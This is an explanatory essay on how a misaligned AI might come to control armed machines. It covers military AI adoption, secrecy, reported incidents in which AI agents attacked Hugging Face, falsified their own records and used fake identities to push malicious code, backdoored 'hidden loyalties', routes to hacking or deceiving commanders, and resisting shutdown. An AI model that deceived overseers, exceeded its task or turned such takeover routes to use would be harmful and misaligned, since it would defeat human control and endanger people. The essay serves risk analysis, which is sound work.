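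The Brennan Center found that a handful of companies receive a growing share of the Pentagon's AI spending. This could weaken checks between the layers. If one copy of a model drafts the target list and another reviews the strike plan, both may have the same blind spots and, if the model is misaligned, the same goal.

### What secrecy could hide

Khursheed and Turner argue that, under secrecy, a government might get early warnings of misalignment and not recognise them, or keep them from people who would. According to Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, users often cannot tell why an AI system made a recommendation, and outsiders cannot see how a national security agency used it. Both problems make it harder for Congress, the courts and inspectors general to hold anyone to account.

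Sometimes even the military cannot tell whether AI contributed to a strike, which leaves it no way to find out whether the AI misbehaved. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, replied that it could not determine whether AI had been involved.

Developers may see even less of how their models behave in military use. An Anthropic executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that Claude runs on an air-gapped military system (one with no connection to outside networks). According to the forum post *When the court said Orwellian*, he said that Anthropic has no remote access, no kill switch and no way to update the model without the Pentagon's knowledge. These arrangements are sensible protection against sabotage, but they presumably also keep the researchers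 who know the model best from observing it.

When AI agents misbehave outside the military, the public can find out. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra investigated the attack and wrote about it publicly. If agents misbehaved inside a classified military network, there might be no outside victim to raise the alarm, and officials could classify the findings of any investigation.

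Public warnings do not always lead to action. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that models in laboratory tests have tried to avoid modification and to escape their servers, and that most people were unconcerned. It suggests they were unconcerned partly because the behaviour was rare and the tests were contrived. If so, military secrecy could do the most harm by hiding incidents in real operations, which would be harder to dismiss.

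The Minab strike came to light despite secrecy. More than 120 House Democrats and 46 Senate Democrats demanded answers within weeks, and officials described the inquiry to reporters. A destroyed school is hard to conceal, but a planning system that slightly distorted its rankings for months would leave much less evidence to leak or photograph.

### Whether armies will keep control

A natural objection is that armies punish disobedience in soldiers and are unlikely to buy machines that disobey, so a system with aims of its own should never get near command. Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, argues along these lines in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), which cites Khursheed and Turner's post as a summary of the view he rejects.

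Steckler thinks the US military is unlikely to hand over enough control for a takeover, partly because it changes so slowly. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is offline, physically guarded and dependent on human operators. The company he served in had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Even AI-enabled drones need people to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

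This is convincing for the weapons. A misaligned system with full control of Maven today would still need thousands of people to load and launch weapons and fly aircraft for it, and they would presumably notice if it directed them to attack their own bases. It could deceive them about whether a building in Iran is a military target far more easily than it could turn them against their own government.

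His argument is weaker for software at headquarters. The Pentagon could connect Maven to the weapons and crews it already had, without replacing any tanks or retraining 2 million people. The crew that launched the Tomahawk at Minab did not need AI on board to act on a bad target record. Old equipment gave no protection there either, because the outdated target database was part of the reason the analyst's warning got lost.

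The objection also treats obedience as evidence of alignment, but a misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity would follow orders too, perhaps more readily than a system with scruples. An army that selects for obedience therefore might not get a system it controls. The Pentagon could reject a model that openly refuses, as it did with Claude, and accept one that conceals its aims.

Testing would help only up to a point. Suppose a planning system makes a serious error once in 10,000 decisions. A test of 1,000 decisions would have a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, while a campaign with 13,000 targets would have about a 73 percent chance of at least one such error. These figures assume the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. A system that could recognise a test might behave perfectly until it was in use, and a longer test would not reveal the problem.

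The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare* reports that military planners worry about manipulation, poisoned data and unintended behaviour in AI systems, and that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wants the government to write better contracts. But an article in Small Wars Journal warns that certificates and access levels can make the problem seem dealt with, even though following a procedure doesn't ensure that anyone is looking after the system. Mistakes may also be hard to correct later. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

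Competition gives armies a reason to go ahead anyway. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Democracy Now! that the Pentagon started the project amid growing concern about China's military technology. Fear of a rival can have this effect whether or not the rival is ahead. Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy AI agents across the battlefield, and its April targeting principles also favor wider use of AI.

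Steckler expects the slow pace of military change to give the world time to become more alert to the dangers. That may be true in Washington, but an army losing ground has less time. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Vyriy, accepts that arming drones with AI could lead to killer robots. In a Wall Street Journal article reposted as *AI in warfare* (2026), he says robots might kill Ukrainians in 50 years, but without robots the Russians will kill them in one year.

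## How a misaligned AI could gain weapons it was not given

A misaligned AI system might want armed machines that no military had put under its command. It could hack existing weapons, get people to use weapons on its behalf, or have new ones built. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people mostly describe such dangers vaguely, without the concrete steps from today's AI to a catastrophe. The steps matter here because some are much easier than others, and evidence that one step is easy can make a whole route look easy.

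### Breaking into existing weapons

In one of Turchin's scenarios, an advanced AI takes over military robots that people have already built. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had assumed that a superintelligence would build its own weapons after working out how proteins fold, which would help it design microscopic machines. Turchin replied that a "young AI", only mildly superintelligent, might not have time for this and would use the existing military infrastructure instead. AI systems can now predict the shapes of proteins very well, but building weapons from proteins would take much more than that, so Turchin's point about time still holds. He also imagined human hackers seizing a centralised robot army, or self-driving cars, civilian drones and home robots.

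In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) showed they could take at least the first step of such a takeover, getting into real computer systems without permission.

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack, based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI. OpenAI had been running a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the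 scoring system would also check how they got them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its infrastructure.

The agents were well organised, although nobody had meant to create the group. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in, although the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

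This is good evidence that AI agents can cooperate on a large attack that nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that they would try to seize weapons, because they carried out the attack to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation did not examine whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

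Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, described in its *Incident Report*. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the open internet and some of the developers' safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them during one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

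None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's secure test environment, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How secure weapons are

Outsiders can't easily judge whether weapons are harder to break into than a company's servers, since governments keep the details secret. A rare public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The report reviewed tests the Pentagon carried out between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still in development.

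The testers routinely found flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. In one case, two people needed an hour to get in and a day to take full control. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens and manipulate the system. A third made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One team worked for several weeks without being detected. In a different test the alarm went off, but it showed red so often that operators had stopped paying attention to it.

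These results are old, and developers can repair a flaw before troops receive the weapon. But developers don't always do so. One test showed that they had fixed only one of 20 flaws found earlier. The tests may also have understated the danger. In most of them, testers worked for a few days to a few weeks and imitated attackers with basic or moderate skills. A determined adversary could spend months or years on a single system.

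One of the better-protected weapons kept out remote attackers but not insiders, who had both an account and physical access. An AI that a military had installed as a planning assistant would start much closer to being an insider.

The Pentagon's networks have become harder to breach since those tests began. ExecutiveGov's *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture* reports that the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, found this for fiscal 2018. But the office did not think the networks were improving faster than adversaries were gaining skill. Four years later, DOT&E recommended a "zero trust" approach, in which defenders assume that an adversary is already inside the network, and said that years of its assessments supported that assumption.

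The Pentagon may now run fewer tests that could find such flaws. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office then removed 90 of the 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the armed services might use a faster purchasing process to avoid certain tests. The cuts affect testing of every kind, so their effect on cybersecurity is unclear.

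Commercial robots can be easier targets. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several models made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. The flaw let an attacker take full control of one robot and spread from it to others nearby. The robots are unarmed, but the case shows how one flaw can expose a whole fleet of identical machines.

### From a company's servers to an army

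An AI that can break into a company's servers may not be able to take command of an army's weapons. Hugging Face is connected to the internet and lets strangers upload files as part of its business, while militaries keep many of their systems on isolated networks. Militaries also encrypt radio links so that a weapon ignores orders sent without the right key. These protections depend on people setting them up correctly, and GAO's testers found unencrypted communications inside some systems.

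Autonomy can make a weapon harder to hijack. A loitering munition that flies without a radio link, as Russia's V2U reportedly can, is unable to receive a forged order in flight. An intruder would have to change the weapon's mission before launch, while a crew still had it. If the intruder succeeded, the crew could not call the weapon back after launch, because it would have no radio link.

The variety of military equipment is a further obstacle. Suppose an army has 20 kinds of weapon, each with its own software, and an intruder has an independent 80 percent chance of gaining control of each kind. It would gain 16 on average, but would have only about a 1 percent chance of gaining all 20. The crews of the remaining weapons could then attack the stolen ones. This protection weakens if armies run many kinds of weapon on the same software. The Pentagon is developing a program to let one operator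 direct a mixed fleet, which would also make it easier for an intruder to take control of several kinds of weapon at once.

A misaligned AI may find it harder to keep control of weapons than to gain it. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. AISI's agents were active for about three days before the security team noticed unusual traffic, but the team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Soldiers would notice much sooner if their own drones attacked them.

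A superintelligence would be a far better hacker than any of these agents, so it might succeed where they failed. It could find flaws that human testers had missed, guess passwords and hide its tracks. But hacking skill alone would not let it send commands by radio to a machine that has no receiver, or load a missile onto a truck. It would need people, or machines that can do the same work, to install the receiver or load the missile.

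### Working through people

An AI system could try to get people's help by forging an order, misleading a commander about the facts, or persuading or paying someone to act for it. A forged order has to convince someone who may call back to check it. False information only has to be plausible, but it works only if the commander would want to attack what it describes. A paid helper can act knowingly but might report the offer.

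AISI's July incident is a small real example of deception. The agent that tried to plant malicious code researched the software project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent files and messages directly to other people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task.

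The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI still thinks several cases were close calls, because the defence depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier. GAO notes that many weapon systems rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. Someone who approved malicious code in a public project might therefore help an attacker reach a weapon without knowing the weapon existed, although the code would still have to pass the military's own checks.

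The evidence that AI can persuade people is stronger than the evidence that it can deceive them for long. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These tasks are very different from military command. A donation is legal, costs the donor a little money and needs nobody else's approval. An officer who orders an unlawful attack risks prison and the lives of the people under their command, and needs subordinates to cooperate. Officers are also trained in when to obey. However, a planning assistant might work with the same officer every day for a year, and instead of arguing for something as strange as a rebellion, it could argue that a particular building was an enemy headquarters.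 The Minab strike showed that an officer can approve a strike on the wrong building without any persuasion.

Deception becomes harder as more people are involved, but only if they judge the order independently. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten people, and each has a 90 percent chance of being fooled. The chance that all ten go along is then about 35 percent. With 100 people, it falls to less than 1 in 30,000. But if they all rely on the same map, intelligence file and planning system, their judgments are not independent, and an error that fools one may fool everyone.

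Autonomous weapons would make it easier for a misaligned AI to trick a military into an unlawful attack, because fewer people would have to go along with it. They would make a massacre easier for a government for the same reason. To send a drone fleet on a false mission, the AI may have to deceive only the few people who approve and launch it, and none of them will be there when the drones find their targets. This link between autonomous weapons and a misaligned AI seems more important than the possibility of hacking drones in flight, but it is an inference, since nobody has tested whether an AI system could mislead a military staff into a large unlawful attack.

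An AI that paid people to help it would not need to deceive an entire chain of command, but it would gain much less force. Intelligence services have long recruited people who did not know whom they were working for, and an AI with money could presumably do the same. A few helpers might move equipment, rent a warehouse or connect one machine to another. Assembling an army would take many more, and each additional recruit could tell the police.

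### Having new weapons built

An AI system that designs weapons and runs the factories could gain weapons without stealing them. It would need a government that wants the weapons, investors or taxpayers to fund them, and workers to build at least the first factories. It would also need some way to keep control of the weapons after the army received them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how this might happen. In one of its two endings, a misaligned American AI system convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. It promises to develop weapons that can withstand them, and the generals overcome their reluctance to take humans out of the loop. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI plans production and directs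 human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. The two countries then agree to a peace deal that the AI systems have designed to benefit themselves, and humans lose control.

In this story, the governments ask for the robots because they fear each other, so nobody has to break into a weapon or forge an order. The story is a scenario rather than evidence, and its dates depend on AI systems becoming superhuman at research before the end of 2027. It also requires both governments to trust systems they cannot check.

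The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. A million robots a month would be 22 times as many, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every ten years, this would take about 45 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that an economy of robots and factories running without human help could double in about a year, and faster if it could trade with the ordinary economy. At one doubling a year, production would reach a million robots a month in about four and a half years.

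The faster rate is speculative, because no factory today can build a copy of itself from raw materials. Turchin listed partly self-replicating factories among the developments that could make drones cheap. He also listed automated engineering, because he thought most of the cost of engineering came from people designing and programming new devices. A superintelligence could do this work quickly. It would have less influence over how long it takes to open a mine, pour concrete or ship a machine tool, and these delays could then limit the pace.

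Ukraine claims to produce 10 million small drones a year, which is close to a million a month. It reached that rate during a war, with human managers and mostly human workers. Cheap drones are much simpler than robots that can work in a factory, and they cannot build their own replacements. But if a misaligned system only needed large numbers of simple weapons, an arms race might supply them without any breakthrough in robotics.

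An AI system that took this route could not build millions of robots secretly, and a government that became suspicious could cut off the factories' electricity. In *AI 2027*, people can see the factories but do not stop them, because everyone believes that the robots are on their own side.

### Hidden loyalties

That belief could be false if the AI system that developed the weapons had built a hidden loyalty into them or their software. A weapon with a hidden loyalty obeys its owner until some condition is met, then serves someone else. In *AI 2027*, an AI system trains its successor to be loyal to it rather than to the company that owns them both. A human developer could also build in a hidden loyalty to seize power, but that would be a case of human misuse rather than a misaligned AI.

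In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. Because the researchers had trained it in deliberately, the experiment does not show that an AI system would develop such behaviour by itself, or that it could do so without its developers noticing.

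A hidden loyalty would be hard to use in the simplest weapons. Software that only matches images to a target profile cannot recognise that a distant AI system has started a takeover, so somebody would have to build in a trigger, such as a date or a coded signal. Inspectors who had the source code and the trained model might find an unexplained radio command, though flaws inside a neural network are much harder to find. The danger is greater in software that gives orders to many weapons, because it receives more information and a single hidden loyalty could redirect a whole fleet. An army that used several independent suppliers would have some protection, unless the suppliers all used the same AI system to write their code.

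## What armed machines would give a misaligned superintelligence

A misaligned superintelligence that gained armed machines by any of these routes would still be software running on computers that people own, power, cool and repair. Even if people could not outthink it, they might still be able to cut its electricity. Armed machines would be useful to it largely because they could stop people from cutting the power.

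Shutting down a rogue AI is harder than it sounds. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and a rogue system could copy itself to any other servers it had access to. Stopping it might require shutting down the internet, or large parts of it, according to Vox. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, complained to Vox that people propose wild ideas for responding as if they were workable.

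Still, every copy needs a suitable computer to run on. The most capable models run on specialised chips, mostly in large data centres that are easy to find and need a steady supply of electricity. A system could hide many copies of its files, but it could not run them quickly if those data centres were switched off.

### What force could protect

Guarding a building is probably the easiest job for an armed machine, because if nobody is supposed to be there, the software only has to detect a person. Much of the difficulty of using autonomous weapons lawfully is in telling combatants from civilians, and a misaligned system might not try to tell a saboteur from a lost hiker.

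But a data centre depends on things outside its fence, including power lines, fuel, cooling water and spare parts. Suppose its electricity arrives over a 100-kilometre line, the system keeps a machine on duty every 500 metres, and each machine spends a third of its time charging or under repair. The system would then need about 300 machines to fill 200 posts. That is affordable and might keep out saboteurs and police, but it would not stop a cruise missile.

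To hold off a national military, the system would need either air defences or a threat serious enough that the government chose not to attack. A threat could work even if the system had no prospect of winning a war. For example, if the system could destroy a city's power supply, a government might tolerate a hostile data centre for some time.

Armed machines could also keep people out of a wider area, such as a mine or an industrial region, so that the system could build there undisturbed. This takes more resources than raiding the same area, because the machines have to be present all the time.

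Finally, a superintelligence could use armed machines to force people to do work it could not do itself, such as repairing its cooling pumps. But threats do not make technicians careful, and sabotage in a power station can look like an honest mistake, although a superintelligence might be good at telling the difference. It might also get better work by paying people, which would not require weapons.

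### Karnofsky's population of AI systems

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. He sets aside why it would try. He assumes that AI systems will be able to do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, that they will coordinate with one another against people, and that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it.

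Karnofsky estimates how many copies of an AI could run by assuming that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and the copies could earn money to rent more servers.

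He accepts that people could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are. The systems would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build military equipment. Human allies might rent it in their own names, so that it looked like any other business. Or the systems might deceive a company about its own servers, which would appear to be earning it money while doing other work. From there the systems could expand, until attacking them looked likely to bring losses as heavy as attacking many of today's small countries would.

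The estimate of 300 million copies is rough, but the argument does not depend much on it. If running a copy cost 100 times as much, there would still be 3 million copies, more than the 2 million or so troops in the US military. It is harder to explain how the copies would gain physical force, since remote workers can write software and trade shares but cannot guard a building in person. Karnofsky calls his account of how they would secure a headquarters necessarily speculative, and most of its early steps rely on people's help.

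Armed machines would shorten that step. Karnofsky thinks widely used AI systems might already be operating many drones and other military equipment, which could make defending some territory fairly easy. He considers this development likely but not necessary.

### Carlsmith's argument and the problem of correction

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a longer argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists several of his premises. One is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, persuasion and military strategy. Another is that these systems will understand what they could gain from power over people. The others are that some of them will seek power in ways nobody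 intended, on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

In the middle of his argument, Carlsmith explains why anyone would deploy such systems. He expects competition to push people into deploying systems that did well in tests but may still seek power later, though not ones that are obviously useless or disobedient. He compares this to breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which could design vaccines and winning military strategies in exchange for food. People would find it hard to keep them in the laboratory, even if they knew the risk.

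Weapons matter most to the premise about scale. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean people noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. Correction is easy when a laboratory catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but much harder when the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Armed machines would also make correction difficult, because people might know exactly where the system was and still be unable to reach it safely.

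Carlsmith thinks humanity might well succeed in correcting a misaligned system. The outcome depends on how strong the system's opponents are as well as how capable it is, and he expects future defences to be much better than those of 2021, partly because other AI systems will help. A force that could overrun a present-day army might therefore fail against the armies that exist when it attacks.

He also rejects the assumption that one AI system has to dominate the world. Chimpanzees have no say in how people run the planet, even though no single human institution governs it. Several misaligned systems with rival armies could leave humans just as powerless. Karnofsky similarly doubts that a balance of power among AI systems would protect people if the systems preferred each other to humans. But the balance could matter a great deal if some of them were on humanity's side and had weapons.

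### One planner and a million machines

A superintelligence with a large robot force would not have to steer each machine. It could choose the objectives, move supplies ahead of time and work out how its opponents would respond. Each machine would only have to travel, recognise something and then attack it or stand guard. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) compares robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI. It warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control, and it counts a misaligned AI among the possible adversaries. The paper covers civilian robots, not machines that states build for war, but the same division of labour applies to both.

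Human armies also separate planning from fighting, so a private does not need to understand the campaign. But a private can notice that an order no longer makes sense. A simple machine would keep following it, so the planner would have to foresee more or send new orders more often.

The bandwidth needed to send those orders depends heavily on how much each machine can do alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner sends each of a million machines a one-kilobyte order every ten minutes. A kilobyte holds about 1,000 characters, enough for coordinates, a target class, a time limit and conditions for breaking off. Together, the orders come to 8 billion bits every ten minutes, or about 13 megabits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry.

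If the planner instead piloted every machine by live video at 2 megabits a second, it would need 2 terabits a second, 150,000 times as much, and would have to interpret a million video streams at once. A mixed arrangement is more plausible. If one machine in 100 sent video at any given moment, the planner would receive 20 gigabits a second, which is a lot for a radio network but not for the cables into a large data centre.

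Onboard autonomy makes the lower figure possible. A vehicle that moves at 30 kilometres an hour and receives orders every ten minutes covers 5 kilometres between them, and it has to steer, avoid obstacles and deal with whatever it meets on its own. The same autonomy frees a human commander from needing a million pilots, so the advantage is not unique to a superintelligence. But a superintelligence could also make a separate, well-chosen plan for each machine, while a human staff would have to give most of the million the same instructions.

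### Force without soldiers

Human rulers depend on other people to use force for them. A dictator cannot personally arrest a million opponents, and regimes have fallen because soldiers refused to shoot. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence and let a small group seize power. If machines can do their work, soldiers and officials can no longer stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

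Armed machines could greatly reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs. Suppose a ruler needs one armed enforcer for every 100 people in a country of 50 million. That is 500,000 enforcers, any of whom might desert or leak the plan. If a machine replaced each enforcer and one person supervised every 1,000 machines, the ruler would need the loyalty of 500 people.

A misaligned superintelligence would gain even more from such machines than the human ruler in this argument, because it would begin with no natural supporters. A dictator, by contrast, can appeal to a party, a religion or a shared enemy. Human soldiers who learned that they were fighting for a machine against their own species would have strong reasons to stop, so the superintelligence would have to keep deceiving them for as long as it used them. It would not need to deceive weapons that obey any order sent with the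 right key.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter also notes that if AI systems took over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person the power, this would suggest that they were doing what they were told. The evidence would be weak, though, because a misaligned system might also wait to seize power until its nominal ruler had disarmed everyone else.

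An army of machines would still depend on people to run the mines, factories and power stations. But a strike at a battery factory takes weeks to weaken an army, while a regiment that refuses to fire changes the outcome that day.

### The militarisation drive

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a superintelligence would seek military power whatever its final goal, which extends the instrumental convergence thesis. In their view, an AI system with goals that have no limit in space or time, or that affect the whole surface of the Earth, will come into conflict with others who want to use the same world differently, and will then have reason to gain the means of defeating them. They call this a militarisation drive and expect it even in a benevolent system, which might need to protect people from other AIs.

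Turchin and Denkenberger list the system's own creators, nation states and rival AI projects among its likely opponents. If 1,000 AI teams succeeded at random times during one year, the typical gap between successes would be about eight hours. They admit that most existing teams work on narrow AI, so the real gap would probably be longer. A system that expected close rivals would have less time to look for a subtle plan, and Turchin and Denkenberger think it would choose simpler and more brutal methods.

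The argument depends on the system having very broad goals. A system with only a limited task would have less reason to prepare for war, and nobody knows how broad the goals of future systems will be. Turchin and Denkenberger also define militarisation as creating any means of killing an opponent or changing the opponent's will without negotiation, which covers hacking as well as tanks. They cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's objection that an AI would be unlikely to build its own military infrastructure because people would see it.

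Their most plausible claim is that a system that turned on its owners early would have more enemies and barriers to overcome than one that first helped its owners gain power.

### Bargaining with an armed AI

A superintelligence could benefit from armed machines without firing them. Goldstein analyses this possibility in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a standard model of war from political science. In the model, two sides can agree on how to divide a pot of resources, which here might be land, energy and computing power, or they can fight over it. A war destroys part of the pot, and the winner takes the rest.

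Let p be the AI side's chance of winning a war and d the fraction of what is at stake that the war would destroy. The AI can expect p(1 − d) from war, so it will refuse any smaller share. Humanity can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will give up at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The gap between these two limits is d, whatever the value of p. Any division inside the gap leaves both sides better off than fighting. The table shows the limits when d is one fifth.

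| AI's chance of winning | Smallest share the AI would accept | Largest share humanity would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 24% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 76% | 96% |

Weapons that raised the AI's chance of winning from 5 to 50 percent would therefore raise the smallest share of everything it would accept from 4 to 40 percent, even if the two sides never fought.

Peace depends on the two sides roughly agreeing about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 70 percent and humanity puts it at 10 percent. The AI will demand at least 56 percent of the pot, and humanity will offer at most 28 percent. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely, because humans and AI have never fought a war and benchmark scores are little help in predicting who would win one. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile, and so feel certain that humanity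 would win. Visible weapons might reduce the disagreement a little, since a government can count armed vehicles more easily than it can measure skill at hacking or planning.

A more serious problem is that the balance of power would keep changing. Suppose there are two periods, each with a pot of the same size to divide, and the winner of a war in the first period takes both pots. Humanity has a 90 percent chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10 percent chance in the second. If it fights in the first period and the war destroys a fifth of both pots, it can expect 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.44 pots. If it waits, it can keep at most the whole first pot and 28 percent of the second, for a total of 1.28. Humanity would therefore do better to fight at once, even if the AI offered to give up everything in the first period.

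An open military build-up would be dangerous for the AI because it would give people a reason to attack before the build-up was complete. A system that understood this would prefer to hide its control over the weapons, or to let governments build them for their own reasons.

An agreement about an off switch has the same defect. Goldstein points out that an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, so the agreement itself changes what each side can demand next. The same applies to an agreement to remove the armed machines around a data centre. Each side would be asking the other to give up its means of enforcing the agreement.

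If war broke out, it might also be hard to limit. Human enemies have often stopped at borders or coastlines, or spared each other's cities, because both sides had something similar to protect. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own to protect. The data centres and power stations it needs may also serve people, which would make it hard to attack what one side depends on without harming the other.

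Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power, because a side that is overwhelmingly stronger has no need to bargain, just as people do not bargain with ants. Power in the model means the chance of winning a war, so even a superintelligence could have roughly human-level power for some time if it had few machines and a vulnerable electricity supply. Armed machines could make it overwhelmingly stronger, and bargaining would then no longer protect anyone.

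### Batteries, jamming and rival armies

A robot army needs a steady flow of supplies, like any other army. If small drones could fly for ten minutes and then needed 50 minutes to recharge, keeping 100 in the air over a site would require 600 drones and 14,400 flights a day. If one flight in 1,000 ended in a crash, the site would lose about 14 drones a day, or nearly nine times its fleet in a year. Fixed sensors and guns with mains power would need far less upkeep, but they cannot pursue anyone or hold a large area.

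Fuel, ammunition and replacement drones would also have to arrive, and high wind or ice can ground small aircraft. A superintelligence could forecast these problems and plan around them, but planning alone could not get charged batteries to a place no truck could reach.

Jamming would weaken the superintelligence's main advantage. A cable could easily carry the 13 megabits a second in the earlier illustration, but the orders have to travel the last few kilometres by radio. Machines that lost the link could finish their current mission but could not receive a better one. The superintelligence's planning would therefore help least where its opponents jammed hardest, and the fighting there would depend more on numbers and on the quality of the narrow software.

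Human armies opposing the superintelligence would have the same software available and their own autonomous weapons, perhaps with AI planners that remained under human control. Turchin and Denkenberger recall Clausewitz's warning that war is always harder than expected, and think a young AI short of time could miscalculate. Its failure would not necessarily make people nearby safer because, they add, its autonomous weapons could go on fighting if it crashed or lost contact with them.

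### Ruling people and killing them

Many of these limits are less severe if the system's goal is to control people rather than kill all of them. The system might need people alive, and permanent control over them would still be an existential catastrophe.

RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether an AI that tried could succeed at the harder task of killing every human. Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

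They concluded that even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through engineered pandemics or extremely powerful greenhouse gases, but thought that causing it either way would be immensely difficult. People are numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

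According to Vermeer, the AI would have to adopt human extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to continue without human support. It would need to manage without that support because some people would survive the first blow, and it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse.

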